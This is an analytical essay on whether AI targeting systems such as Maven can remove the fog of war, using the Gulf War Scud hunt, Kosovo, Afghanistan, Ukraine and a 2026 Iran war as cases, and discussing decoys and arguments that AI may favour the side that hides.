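The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy on 9 January. The strategy orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and requires that they receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Officials may waive any testing or contracting rule that the law does not require.

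The strategy says that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't do quite what their users want. It requires the department to measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it, and its "mission impact", but not its error rates.

On 9 March Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), he wrote that this would supply the "stable funding" commanders needed "to fight and win wars". The change was due by the end of September. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion program that helps manage strikes.

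Every American regional command already used Maven when Feinberg wrote. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, the 20,000 users reported in May 2025 would have grown to about 80,000 by May 2026. Stanley told Congress that month that there were "over 50 thousand", which suggests slower growth unless the figures measure different things. By September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and officials were adding supply and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In October, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that every Marine command could now use it.

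NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. It reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Other accounts give August, when the centre reposted the news. The milestone was technical in that a NATO agency certified that the software met the requirements of the alliance's operational headquarters, and a separate board cleared it for classified networks. Neither decision shows that staffs using it see an enemy more clearly.

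The exercises don't settle that either. M. L. R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that about 550 people used Maven at the Joint Warfare Centre. But the centre's commander said that one exercise tested Maven's ability to automate the script and the opposing force's responses. In that exercise, the software was helping to run a simulated enemy, which is much easier than finding a real one.

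NATO's version runs models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and the alliance keeps the data in its own data centres. Some allies want more independence. The French Army has developed its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*.

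Having access to a system also doesn't mean that officers use it. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who runs NATO's Maven task force, told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in November 2026 that the generals support the system but many officers of his rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

### Who promises what

Few people in authority now say that AI will remove the fog. Stanley's office says the wider American effort to link sensors with commanders gives "a clearer picture of the current situation in the fog of war", which implies the fog will remain. The boldest promises come from companies and from people writing for investors.

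Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models and sells software to the Pentagon, makes the strongest claim. Its paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) promises that AI agents will "eliminate" the interruptions and pauses in war that Clausewitz described. He thought wars paused because commanders hesitate, because they know too little about the enemy, and because defending is easier than attacking. Faster staff work might help with the second cause, but an army could plan perfectly and still wait because the enemy was well dug in.

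Elsewhere Scale AI makes only the middle claim, that American commanders will decide with more clarity and speed than any adversary. The company compares this to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one by the other. But chess players can already see the whole board, so the comparison assumes the seeing and sorting that the software is supposed to provide.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026), an article for people considering Palantir's shares, claims that AI targeting deters attacks by "eliminating the fog of war on one side". Those are the website's words, not Karp's. *At Palantir's Developer Conference, AI Is Built to Win Wars* reports that Karp said at the conference, held during the Iran war, that the company was built to give American troops "an unfair advantage". This is the middle claim. He did not say how large the advantage was or how anyone would measure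 it.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was more specific, telling Bloomberg TV that people would remember Iran as the first large operation "driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). This is mostly a modest claim, though it sounds historic, because a staff can be more productive without winning. Sankar also said that America built 154 types of aircraft in the Second World War and that perhaps ten of them mattered. That is a fairer use of history than Westmoreland's appeal to the tank.

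Commanders tend to move from the modest claim to the middle one. In a video about Iran, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Cooper said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that it helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans would always decide what to shoot. The claim about outpacing the enemy depends on how fast the Iranians could react, and he offered no evidence about that.

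Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and that the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. The number of strikes measures only how much the staff produced. In September he described the aim more simply as "making better decisions faster", though it is easier to test whether decisions are faster than whether they are better.

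NATO's officers have been more careful. Vice Admiral James Morley, whose headquarters was about to receive Maven, told Janes in March 2026 that it would improve understanding and decisions but that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Colonel David promised more than Morley. AFCEA reported that he told a conference NATO was "drowning with data" but "starving for wisdom", and he recommended Maven as the remedy.

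Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has gone furthest in describing a transparent battlefield. He has a financial interest in the subject, having founded companies that make AI drones for Ukraine. According to DroneXL (2024), he said the war had turned him into a "licensed arms dealer". In an interview with Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, he argued that an army should be judged by how well its whole system can see, decide, strike and adapt faster than its adversary, which is the middle claim. He also expected sensors and drones to create a new no-man's-land where "anything that moves can be struck", which is close to the strong claim about location.

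These two predictions are in tension. If both armies can hit whatever moves, neither can easily advance, so better surveillance may produce a stalemate like that of the original no-man's-land. Schmidt proposes sending robots in first to absorb the fire.

Tsvok, who works for a government at war and has no product to sell, makes the middle claim. He expects a "war of operating systems" between Ukraine and Russia within three to five years if the war continues, which assumes that Russia will have such a system too. He thinks the side whose system has more data and understands it better will gain the advantage. But the side with more data may not understand it better, since Clausewitz's commander understood his situation less well as he collected more facts.

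Some independent writers are almost as confident. Elise Annett is a research fellow at the National Defense University, which published Owens's case in 1995. She writes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that differences in decision-making ability and speed "will prove to be decisive". She argues this but does not test it, and she wants the Pentagon to measure the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

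### The same forecast, with three differences

Current claims for AI repeat the four steps of the 1995 argument almost unchanged. Scale AI says that AI agents are a definitive break from network-centric warfare, but it uses the same historical example as Alberts and colleagues, the radar network that helped Britain in 1940. Grossman and Goldman trace their goal of "analytic superiority" to the mid-1990s, when Andrew Marshall, head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, predicted that information superiority would be important.

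The urgency is also the same. Owens wanted the Pentagon to speed up while the United States was ahead, and Hegseth wants it to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". In 1966, Deitchman and colleagues set the same condition for the barrier on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

Since 1995, software has become able to do much of the sorting of battlefield information. Detection models now recognize targets routinely, if imperfectly, as Owens expected. He treated understanding the information as more of the same processing, and language models now at least attempt it. His forecast is therefore more plausible than when he made it. Critics can also test it by comparing a model's assessment of the enemy's plan with what the enemy later did.

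Cheap drones are the second difference. The sensors Owens had in mind included large radar aircraft, which few countries could afford. In a talk published by the Milken Institute (2025), Schmidt put Ukraine's production goal for 2025 at 10 million drones, and most were simple machines that a pilot steers by video. Software has made them harder to stop. Grossman and Goldman describe how a Ukrainian pilot marks a target from outside the range of Russian jammers and hands control to an image model. The model finds the marked patch of pixels in each new frame and steers the drone towards it without a radio link. One inexpensive machine can now both spot and strike a target, and many armies can buy it.

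The third difference, that opponents now have or are building similar systems, weakens the middle claim most. Owens promised a large edge only while the opponent had no similar system. Today Russia launches thousands of drones a day, as Ukraine does. Scale AI itself warns that China is racing to build AI-assisted command systems, and Grossman and Goldman count the Chinese language model DeepSeek, which surprised the industry in 2025, as an advance by an adversary. Smith argues that AI is giving many more people and organizations access to analysis that once required specialist staff. Hegseth's 30-day rule brings the newest models to American troops quickly, but only after the companies have released them to the public.

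American forces still have advantages that a rival can't simply buy, including satellites, classified data and long experience. But an enemy that lacks them can still reduce the lead by attacking the computers, as Owens's critics had warned. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the Iran war.

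## Whether everything that matters can be seen when the enemy hides

The rest of the forecast depends on its first step, seeing what matters. The American-led coalition managed this on the night of 30 January 1991, two weeks into the Gulf War, when it was still fighting mainly from the air. Saddam Hussein wanted a ground battle bloody enough to turn American opinion against the war, and he assumed that his troops could move after dark despite the coalition's aircraft. The crew of an E-8 radar aircraft, also known as JSTARS, detected at least two Iraqi brigades trying to move south through eastern Kuwait. Watts records that air attacks stopped both before they reached the Saudi border, and that Saddam never tried such a move again.

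The E-8's radar picked out vehicles by their motion. Radar waves come back from a moving truck at a slightly different frequency than from the ground, so a column on a desert road stands out, while a parked truck is much harder to find. The coalition did not catch other Iraqi troops who had entered Khafji, the Saudi town that gave the battle its name, the night before. But an army that had to move in numbers could no longer rely on darkness to hide it.

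The front in Ukraine is probably the most closely watched battlefield in history. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated that the two sides together had 25 to 50 drones in the air at any moment over each ten kilometres of front. By late 2025 soldiers were describing a "kill zone" that reached some 15 to 20 kilometres back from the line, where drones were likely to find and attack any moving vehicle. Ruitenberg (2026), in *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield*, reports that observation is now nearly continuous and that neither army can gather a large force without exposing it to destruction. Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*, reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a conference in September 2026 that a new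 Russian recruit may survive as little as 20 to 30 minutes in some places. Caine was describing the worst places, so the figure is a poor guide to how long the average recruit survives.

This is the best evidence for the first step. Within that zone, Schmidt's prediction that anything that moves can be struck is close to true. Observation is sparser outside it, and even inside it, cellars, trees and bad weather hide people. In November 2025, Russian troops moved into the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk in fog that had blinded many of the drones.

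### Scud launchers and nuclear sites in Iraq

During the same weeks that it stopped two brigades on the road, the coalition could not find Iraq's mobile missile launchers. Iraq fired modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Many came from large trucks that drove to a surveyed spot, launched and left. Frontline's *SS-1 Scud* reproduces the findings of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official study whose summary Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen published in 1993. Coalition aircraft made about 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's missiles. Their crews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Keaney and Cohen could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed any.

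Most of the crews had hit something, but Keaney and Cohen concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that happened to have a launcher's signature (the pattern of heat or radar energy by which an operator recognizes an object). UN inspectors who went to Iraq afterwards found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, and many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

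Crews often failed to find a launcher even when they knew roughly where to look. More than 80 per cent of the launches came at night, and on 42 occasions the crews of strike aircraft already overhead saw a missile go up. They could then locate the launcher precisely enough to drop a bomb in only eight of those cases. These 42 should have been the easiest cases, because the flame had just shown where the launcher was.

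Much of the difficulty came from how quickly the search area grew. A launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after it fired, so a pilot who arrived then had to search a circle of about 78 square miles. After twenty minutes the circle covered about 314 square miles, because the area grows with the square of the delay. Launchers could not drive everywhere, so the true search area was smaller, but it also contained ordinary trucks and places to hide. The same arithmetic is a good argument for faster software, because halving the delay cuts the search area to a quarter.

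The hunt may have reduced launches without finding anything, because crews could not fire while they were hiding. Coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, and the Air Force maintained that these attacks sharply reduced launches. Iraq fired fewer missiles as the war went on, and its weekly average of 14.7 was lower than in its missile attacks on Iranian cities in 1988. But it is hard to separate the effect of the hunt from Iraq's own choices about when to use its missiles.

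Iraq's nuclear programme was a more serious miss. After Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Western governments mostly believed that Iraq's work on nuclear weapons lay dormant for five or six years. According to Watts, the Iraqis had learned from the attack. A plutonium bomb needs reactors, which are large and cannot be moved, so they switched to enriched uranium and pursued three methods of enrichment at once. They spread the work over many places, bought parts through front companies, deceived international inspectors and built decoy facilities.

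The Air Power Survey counted two Iraqi nuclear targets on the coalition's list when the bombing began in 1991 and eight by the end of the war, fewer than half of the more than twenty sites that UN inspectors later uncovered. Once the bombing started, the Iraqis also moved and hid nuclear material. The coalition had laser-guided bombs that could hit a chosen building, but its planners didn't know which buildings to choose. Photographs of an ordinary-looking factory would not have helped them much, because they had misunderstood how the whole programme worked. The inspectors succeeded because they could enter the sites.

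Something similar may have happened in Iran in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that satellite images from the days before the American strikes showed bulldozers and trucks, and that experts suspected Iran had moved its half-ton of enriched uranium to an unknown location. The satellites had recorded the trucks, but analysts needed to know what they carried and where they went. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) notes that the American B-2 bombers on the mission also used deception, to keep Iran from knowing where or when they would strike.

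### Kosovo and the Shah-i-Kot valley

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days to drive them out of Kosovo. Its pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many of the defences, over woods, villages and cloud. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and built decoys, including fake guns made from logs and old truck wheels and a fake bridge made from plastic sheeting.

In June 1999 Pentagon leaders said NATO had destroyed about 120 Yugoslav tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 guns and mortars. That September NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said 93 tanks had been hit. *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 that an Air Force team had found 14 destroyed tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 guns when it searched the ground. The Air Force disputed the report, and NATO's defenders pointed out that the Yugoslavs could have towed away damaged tanks before anyone counted, so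 the true number may be well above 14. But even Clark's figure was lower than the Pentagon's, and the Yugoslav army left Kosovo with a great deal of equipment.

NATO had no army on the ground in Kosovo to force the Yugoslavs into the open, so the Yugoslavs could leave a tank under a tree for a week, whereas Saddam's brigades had to use the road.

Afghanistan is a better test, because the defenders changed their behaviour within a few months while the American sensors stayed much the same. Stephen Biddle, an analyst at the US Army War College, interviewed 46 participants and inspected the terrain for his study of the campaign. He writes in *Afghanistan and Future Warfare* that in the first weeks the Taliban often sat on exposed ridgelines and made little effort to conceal themselves. American observers could spot them from very far away and call in bombs.

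By March 2002 the remaining al Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley had learned to dig in and hide. American and allied Afghan troops attacked them that month in Operation Anaconda. *Pentagon Gadget Fetish Questioned* (2003) reports Biddle's finding that the Americans had aimed every available surveillance system at a battlefield only ten kilometres square, yet had located no more than half of the al Qaeda positions before the fight. The Americans won, with eight dead and more than fifty wounded.

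This is strong evidence that a few months' experience and some digging could defeat the best sensors of 2002, but weaker evidence about 2026. The Americans had a small number of Predator drones over the valley, whereas a brigade in Ukraine today might have dozens of small drones over a much smaller area. They would be more likely to spot a fighter who leaves his hole once a day for water.

### Iran's missile launchers in 2026

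The war that began on 28 February 2026 closely resembled the Scud hunt, but with 35 more years of technology. Iran fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers, and the American and Israeli air forces searched for the launchers with drones, satellites and, on the American side, Maven. By the start of April the Americans had struck more than 12,300 targets of all kinds.

By their own count, they did far better than the coalition had in 1991. Israel said in March that it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of Iran's estimated 470 launchers, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers still intact*. That would be about 280 launchers, against none that Keaney and Cohen could confirm in Iraq. In 1991, only inspectors on the ground could find out how wrong the attackers' counts were.

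The allies disagreed about how many launchers were left. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that after five weeks American intelligence agencies believed roughly half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials put the operational share at 20 to 25 per cent. The Americans may have counted launchers that bombs had buried but not destroyed, which the Israelis left out. If both started from 470 launchers, the Americans thought about 235 remained and the Israelis about 94 to 118. The difference of more than a hundred seems to depend largely on whether the Iranians could dig out the buried ones.

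On 11 April, during a ceasefire, Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported an American assessment that Iran could still repair many of its damaged launchers or dig them out. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that classified American assessments in early May showed Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of its 33 sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

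Those 33 sites show that much of the problem was no longer finding the targets. The Americans knew where the tunnels were but had trouble finding out what was inside and destroying it under the rock. Hegseth's promise to reporters that the Iranians "will go underground, but we will find them" therefore addressed only part of the problem. Mobile launchers were a more familiar difficulty. Britzky and colleagues' sources said that Iranian crews had some success in firing and driving away before anyone could track them, as the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, had done earlier. Iran also used decoys, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*.

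Like the Air Force after 1991, the Pentagon pointed to the fall in launches. Hegseth said on 19 March that Iranian missile attacks on American forces were down 90 per cent. That fall mattered to the people under the missiles, whatever caused it. But it does not show how many launchers were destroyed, because launchers also stop firing when they are stuck in blocked tunnels or their crews are waiting.

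Estimates of the missiles themselves are no firmer. In June President Donald Trump said that Iran had 21 or 22 per cent of its missiles left, up from the 18 per cent he gave in May (AFP, *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*). In November American officials estimated that it had between 1,500 and 2,500 (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*). Even the lower figure was more than half of the pre-war stock.

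The two figures are hard to reconcile. If 1,500 is more than half of Iran's pre-war stock, Iran had fewer than 3,000 missiles before the war, and 22 per cent of that is less than 660. American intelligence agencies think Iran can build about 50 a month, so it could have added about 250 between June and November, for a total of around 900 at most. Unless Iran obtained hundreds more elsewhere, Trump's figure was much too low or the November estimate is much too high. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such estimates "can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

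This evidence shows that an enemy with decades to dig can hide much of what matters most from the world's best-equipped air forces, even after they gain control of the sky. It can't be used to judge how well AI finds launchers, because neither government has published how many its software found or missed.

### Decoys, jamming and the attack into Kursk

Ukraine has had no such advantage over its enemy, and both armies hide constantly. In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that the Ukrainians had built wooden copies of HIMARS, the American truck that fires guided rockets. The copies looked real enough through a Russian drone's camera that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. That exchange strongly favors Ukraine, because a cruise missile costs far more than a wooden copy. The advantage shrinks when the attacker can use a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, so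 cheap drones have probably made each decoy less valuable while increasing the need for decoys.

Jamming disrupts the link between the drone and the person watching. Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Russia had about one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front, and that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month. Engineers responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and with image models that take over when the radio link fails. Many of the large number of drones over Ukraine replace those lost to jammers and guns.

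Ukraine's attack into Russia's Kursk region showed that a large force could still surprise its enemy in this war. On 6 August 2024 several thousand Ukrainian troops crossed the border with armoured vehicles. Within a week Ukraine's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said they held about 1,000 square kilometres. The troops had gathered behind a quiet stretch of border that Russia guarded thinly, often with conscripts, and very few people knew the plan. Jammers went in with the first units to cut Russian drones off from their pilots. Russian documents that *The Guardian* later examined contained months of warnings about an attack there, so Russia was surprised partly because it misjudged what Ukraine meant to do.

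Kursk therefore weakens the strong claim less than it may seem to. Both armies had concentrated their drones along the active front, so observation was dense there, and Ukraine attacked where Russia had few. Russia then closed that gap by bringing in reinforcements and its best drone units, which made the road supplying the Ukrainian troops extremely dangerous. Ukraine could still hide an army long enough to start an offensive, but it couldn't keep its supply trucks hidden for eight months, and by the spring of 2025 it had lost nearly all of the ground.

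### Armies prepare to hide

Officers who have studied Ukraine now assume in their plans that the enemy will see them. General Bruno Baratz, who heads the French Army's Future Combat Command, told Ruitenberg that the front has become a "zone of death" and compared it to the First World War. He said that new technology must above all help the army break the stalemate by restoring some "opacity". He is considering decoys, jamming and false command posts that give off the radio signals of real ones. The brigade that hosted him displayed an inflatable copy of the Caesar, a French truck-mounted howitzer. Baratz wants to deceive the enemy's sensors just long enough to gather a force, break through and start moving again.

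The US Army is drawing similar conclusions. Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues that trying to avoid detection is no longer enough, and that the Army must teach small units to deceive. Trevithick's *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (2026) reports that deception is becoming a main job for drones and other uncrewed machines in the Army's new concept of operations. Daniels's *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (2026) advises American forces to expect poor connections or none in most future operations. Such conditions would also weaken any system that depends on sending pictures back to headquarters. Caine told the same September conference that the side that can "see first" will have the advantage, and that American formations must expect the enemy to track them in real time.

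*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI mislabels it. The troops also practise feeding false data into the enemy's systems and overloading them with noise.

These plans suggest that armies expect enemy drones to find real howitzers, and expect inflatable ones to fool at least some drone operators. But the French decoy has yet to fool anyone in a war. Baratz himself said that AI-driven analysis of images taken at many wavelengths is beginning to reveal what lies under trees.

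### Whether AI favours the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, has made the most developed case that better computers need not help the side that is looking. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI could help the hider as much as the finder, or more. Most of the optimists assume that the finder must benefit. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible in the next quarter-century to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth".

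Their argument starts from an old imbalance, which is that the hider knows the truth about its own forces and the finder does not. Deception still failed to dominate earlier wars because planners went about it haphazardly and commanders disliked committing troops and equipment to it. A trick that the enemy sees through is worse than useless. AI could make deception systematic. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes and a second tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. Engineers have used such networks to make photographs of people who do not exist, and an army could use them to produce the radar or radio signature of a nonexistent missile battery.

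The hider can also corrupt the data used to train the finder's software. A program that detects fakes needs examples of real signals, so the hider can add flaws typical of fakes to its own genuine radio traffic. The program may then learn to dismiss real signals. Geist and Blumenthal imagine a "fog of war machine", an automated planner that combines such tricks with decoys and carefully placed real equipment. It would be designed to make the finder's data too ambiguous for people or software to interpret.

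Geist extended the argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin (2025) reviews in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Geist argues that a finder who suspects some reports are false needs a theory about which ones to ignore. More reports won't supply that theory, because they might be false too.

The other part concerns computing. Suppose ten trucks cross an area, and three sensors of different kinds each report ten unlabelled detections. Software has to work out which detections belong to the same truck. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to match the reports of two sensors, and (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match all three. If the enemy adds five convincing decoys, the number rises to (15!)², or about 1.7 trillion trillion.

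With two sensors, a computer can always find the best match quickly, without trying every combination. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Adding a sensor can rule out some wrong pictures, but it also makes the calculation larger. Geist concludes that nobody can count on computers, however powerful, to lift the fog of war.

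RAND took up the argument in January 2026 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). Its recommendations include that American forces use AI for deception and for fielding large numbers of cheap machines. According to a summary in ScienceBlog, *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND's version of the fog machine would direct swarms of decoys, time movements for the gaps between satellite passes, generate false radio traffic and occasionally reveal real units to add to the confusion. Burdette et al. add that even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it does not have. Geist is one of the seven authors, so the report develops his argument but does not independently confirm it. They call their assessment preliminary, and the case rests more on theory than on trials.

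Lin admires the book but gives the best reply to the argument about computing. NP-hardness describes the worst case. Most battlefields may be much easier, and a system that works on those would be very useful to a commander. Software can also compute a nearly optimal answer, which often takes far less time. Both points depend on the designers understanding the battlefield well enough to know which simplifications are safe.

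An enemy will deliberately try to create the hard cases. An approximate method may guarantee a picture that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, but this guarantee is weaker than it seems, because two pictures can fit almost equally well and show the tanks in different villages.

The finder has better replies outside computer science. A convincing decoy must look right to a camera, a heat sensor and a radar for days. A gun that never fires and is never resupplied eventually looks false to anyone who keeps watching. The hider also faces uncertainty. Geist and Blumenthal quote the scholar Paul Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove a deception will work, and a general who has staked an attack on one can't easily check whether the enemy believes it. AI also has an advantage in searching. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper of 2021, describes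 it as much faster and better than people at finding hidden objects in a cluttered scene, though also easy to fool.

Hiding also limits what a force can do, which the theory tends to leave out. Al Qaeda's fighters in the Shah-i-Kot, the Yugoslav tanks under the trees and Iran's buried launchers survived largely because they stayed still or came out briefly. Saddam's brigades and the armies in Ukraine needed to move in numbers, and searchers have had the most success against forces that do. Drones that force a brigade to break into groups of three have already achieved a good deal, even if they don't find everyone.

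The hider's chances depend heavily on how much the finder needs to find. A commander who wants to stop a column of a hundred vehicles may succeed by finding forty. Lin's review is mainly about nuclear weapons, where some analysts fear that AI will let one country locate all of another's mobile missiles and submarines and destroy them in a surprise attack. If the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of twenty launchers, it would find all of them only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). The defender would also try to lower that detection rate by building decoys and testing them against copies of the attacker's sensors. A first strike could therefore be far too dangerous to attempt, even with a detection rate high enough for stopping an armoured brigade.

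## Whether data can be sorted into a true picture in time

The case for the forecast is strongest at this second step, because turning detections into a true picture in time is largely clerical work, which software does well.

### Losing track of one's own side, 1991 to 2002

At the end of the Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, did not know where his own leading troops were. He chose the airfield at Safwan, just inside Iraq, for the ceasefire talks because he believed the American VII Corps had taken the area. On 1 March 1991, a day after the fighting stopped, he learned that Iraqi troops still held it. An American cavalry squadron had to persuade a larger Iraqi force to leave.

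His map could show the corps in the wrong place even though it was not hiding from him, because officers updated the map from radio and telephone reports that could be hours old and were sometimes wrong. The daily plan for the air war was also hard to pass on. The Navy's carriers could not receive it electronically, so aircraft flew copies out to the ships.

Eleven years later, headquarters could watch a battle live and still fail to warn the troops in it. During Operation Anaconda, staff far from the fighting watched drone video of the mountain Takur Ghar, where al Qaeda fighters had already fired on two American helicopters. A third helicopter, carrying Army Rangers, then landed within range of the same fighters because a warning to land elsewhere had not reached it. Seven Americans died in the battle. Watts quotes the American commander, General Tommy Franks, as saying of the fight that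 "it showed fog, uncertainty, it showed friction".

### Counting destroyed tanks

The longest argument about information in the 1991 war was over bomb damage assessment, which means finding out what a strike destroyed. Schwarzkopf wanted air attacks to destroy about half of the Iraqi armour in and around Kuwait before he sent in ground troops, so his staff needed a running count of wrecked tanks.

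Pilots' claims were too high, partly because several crews could hit the same tank. The staff therefore counted only a third of the claims from A-10 attack aircraft and half of those from F-111 bombers, which recorded video of their hits. The CIA counted only what looked wrecked in satellite photographs. Its count was probably too low, because a bomb can ruin a tank's interior and leave it looking intact from above. Shortly before the ground attack, Schwarzkopf's headquarters believed that aircraft had destroyed about 1,700 of roughly 4,300 tanks, but the CIA could confirm only about a third of those.

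The dispute went to the White House, which sided with Schwarzkopf, and the ground attack began on 24 February. A congressional committee later found that his headquarters had roughly doubled the true number for some of the best Iraqi divisions. The attack still succeeded within 100 hours. The bad count did little harm because the Iraqis were so much weaker, but the same error could have been disastrous against a stronger army.

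Maven's live view of each strike should make simple cases easier to judge, but it cannot show whether a launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance still works. American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about this in 2026.

### Friendly vehicles and Objective Peach, 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the US Army had an answer to Schwarzkopf's problem at Safwan. It had fitted more than a thousand vehicles and helicopters with Blue Force Tracker, a satellite terminal that reported its own position every few minutes and showed the other terminals as blue icons on a digital map. Crews could find one another at night and in the sandstorm that halted much of the advance in late March, and headquarters could follow the columns without asking for reports.

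This was an unusually clear success for the 1990s vision, since the older system had failed at the same task against the same enemy. But it depended on vehicles having trackers. On 23 March a supply convoy without them took a wrong turn into the city of Nasiriyah, where Iraqi fighters killed eleven American soldiers.

Tracking friendly vehicles is also the easiest form of sorting. Each vehicle carries a device that transmits its type and location, so nobody has to work out whether it is a tank or a fuel truck.

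The same army had much less success with Iraqi vehicles. On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion, with about 1,000 soldiers and 30 tanks, captured a bridge over the Euphrates some 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. The bridge, which planners called Objective Peach, was among the most important places in the campaign because the main American attack on the capital was going to cross there.

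Marcone later told the magazine *Technology Review* that he had received almost no information about the Iraqis defending the bridge. That evening headquarters warned him that one Iraqi brigade was approaching from the direction of Baghdad's airport. During the night three brigades attacked from different directions, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Marcone's battalion held the bridge, but it learned about most of the attacking force only through combat.

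Some of the missing information may have existed at higher headquarters. RAND researchers who studied the campaign found that division headquarters and the headquarters above them had a fairly good view, but the battalions and brigades in front did not. The advancing columns had outrun the radio relays that carried large files, so downloads took hours and computers froze. The blue icons kept working because position reports are tiny and could go by satellite. An image of an Iraqi brigade is a much larger file, and someone had to interpret it first.

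### How much time Maven saves

Detection software and faster links address both of those delays, and the reported gains are large. According to CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports that Palantir's executives repeated the comparison to investors.

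If the comparison is fair, each person now does the work of a hundred. But the corps achieved this in exercises, where staff do not face a live enemy or months of exhaustion, and the comparison measures pace, not mistakes.

A targeting officer in the same corps gave Bloomberg a more modest estimate in 2024. The officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. Both estimates can be true, since software may save far more time in gathering the data than in the final approval. The Stack also describes a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

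The most repeated figure comes from the war in Iran, where American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper's comparison with 2003 showed only about a twofold increase, so at least one of these comparisons must measure something other than targets struck, such as how fast a staff can plan.

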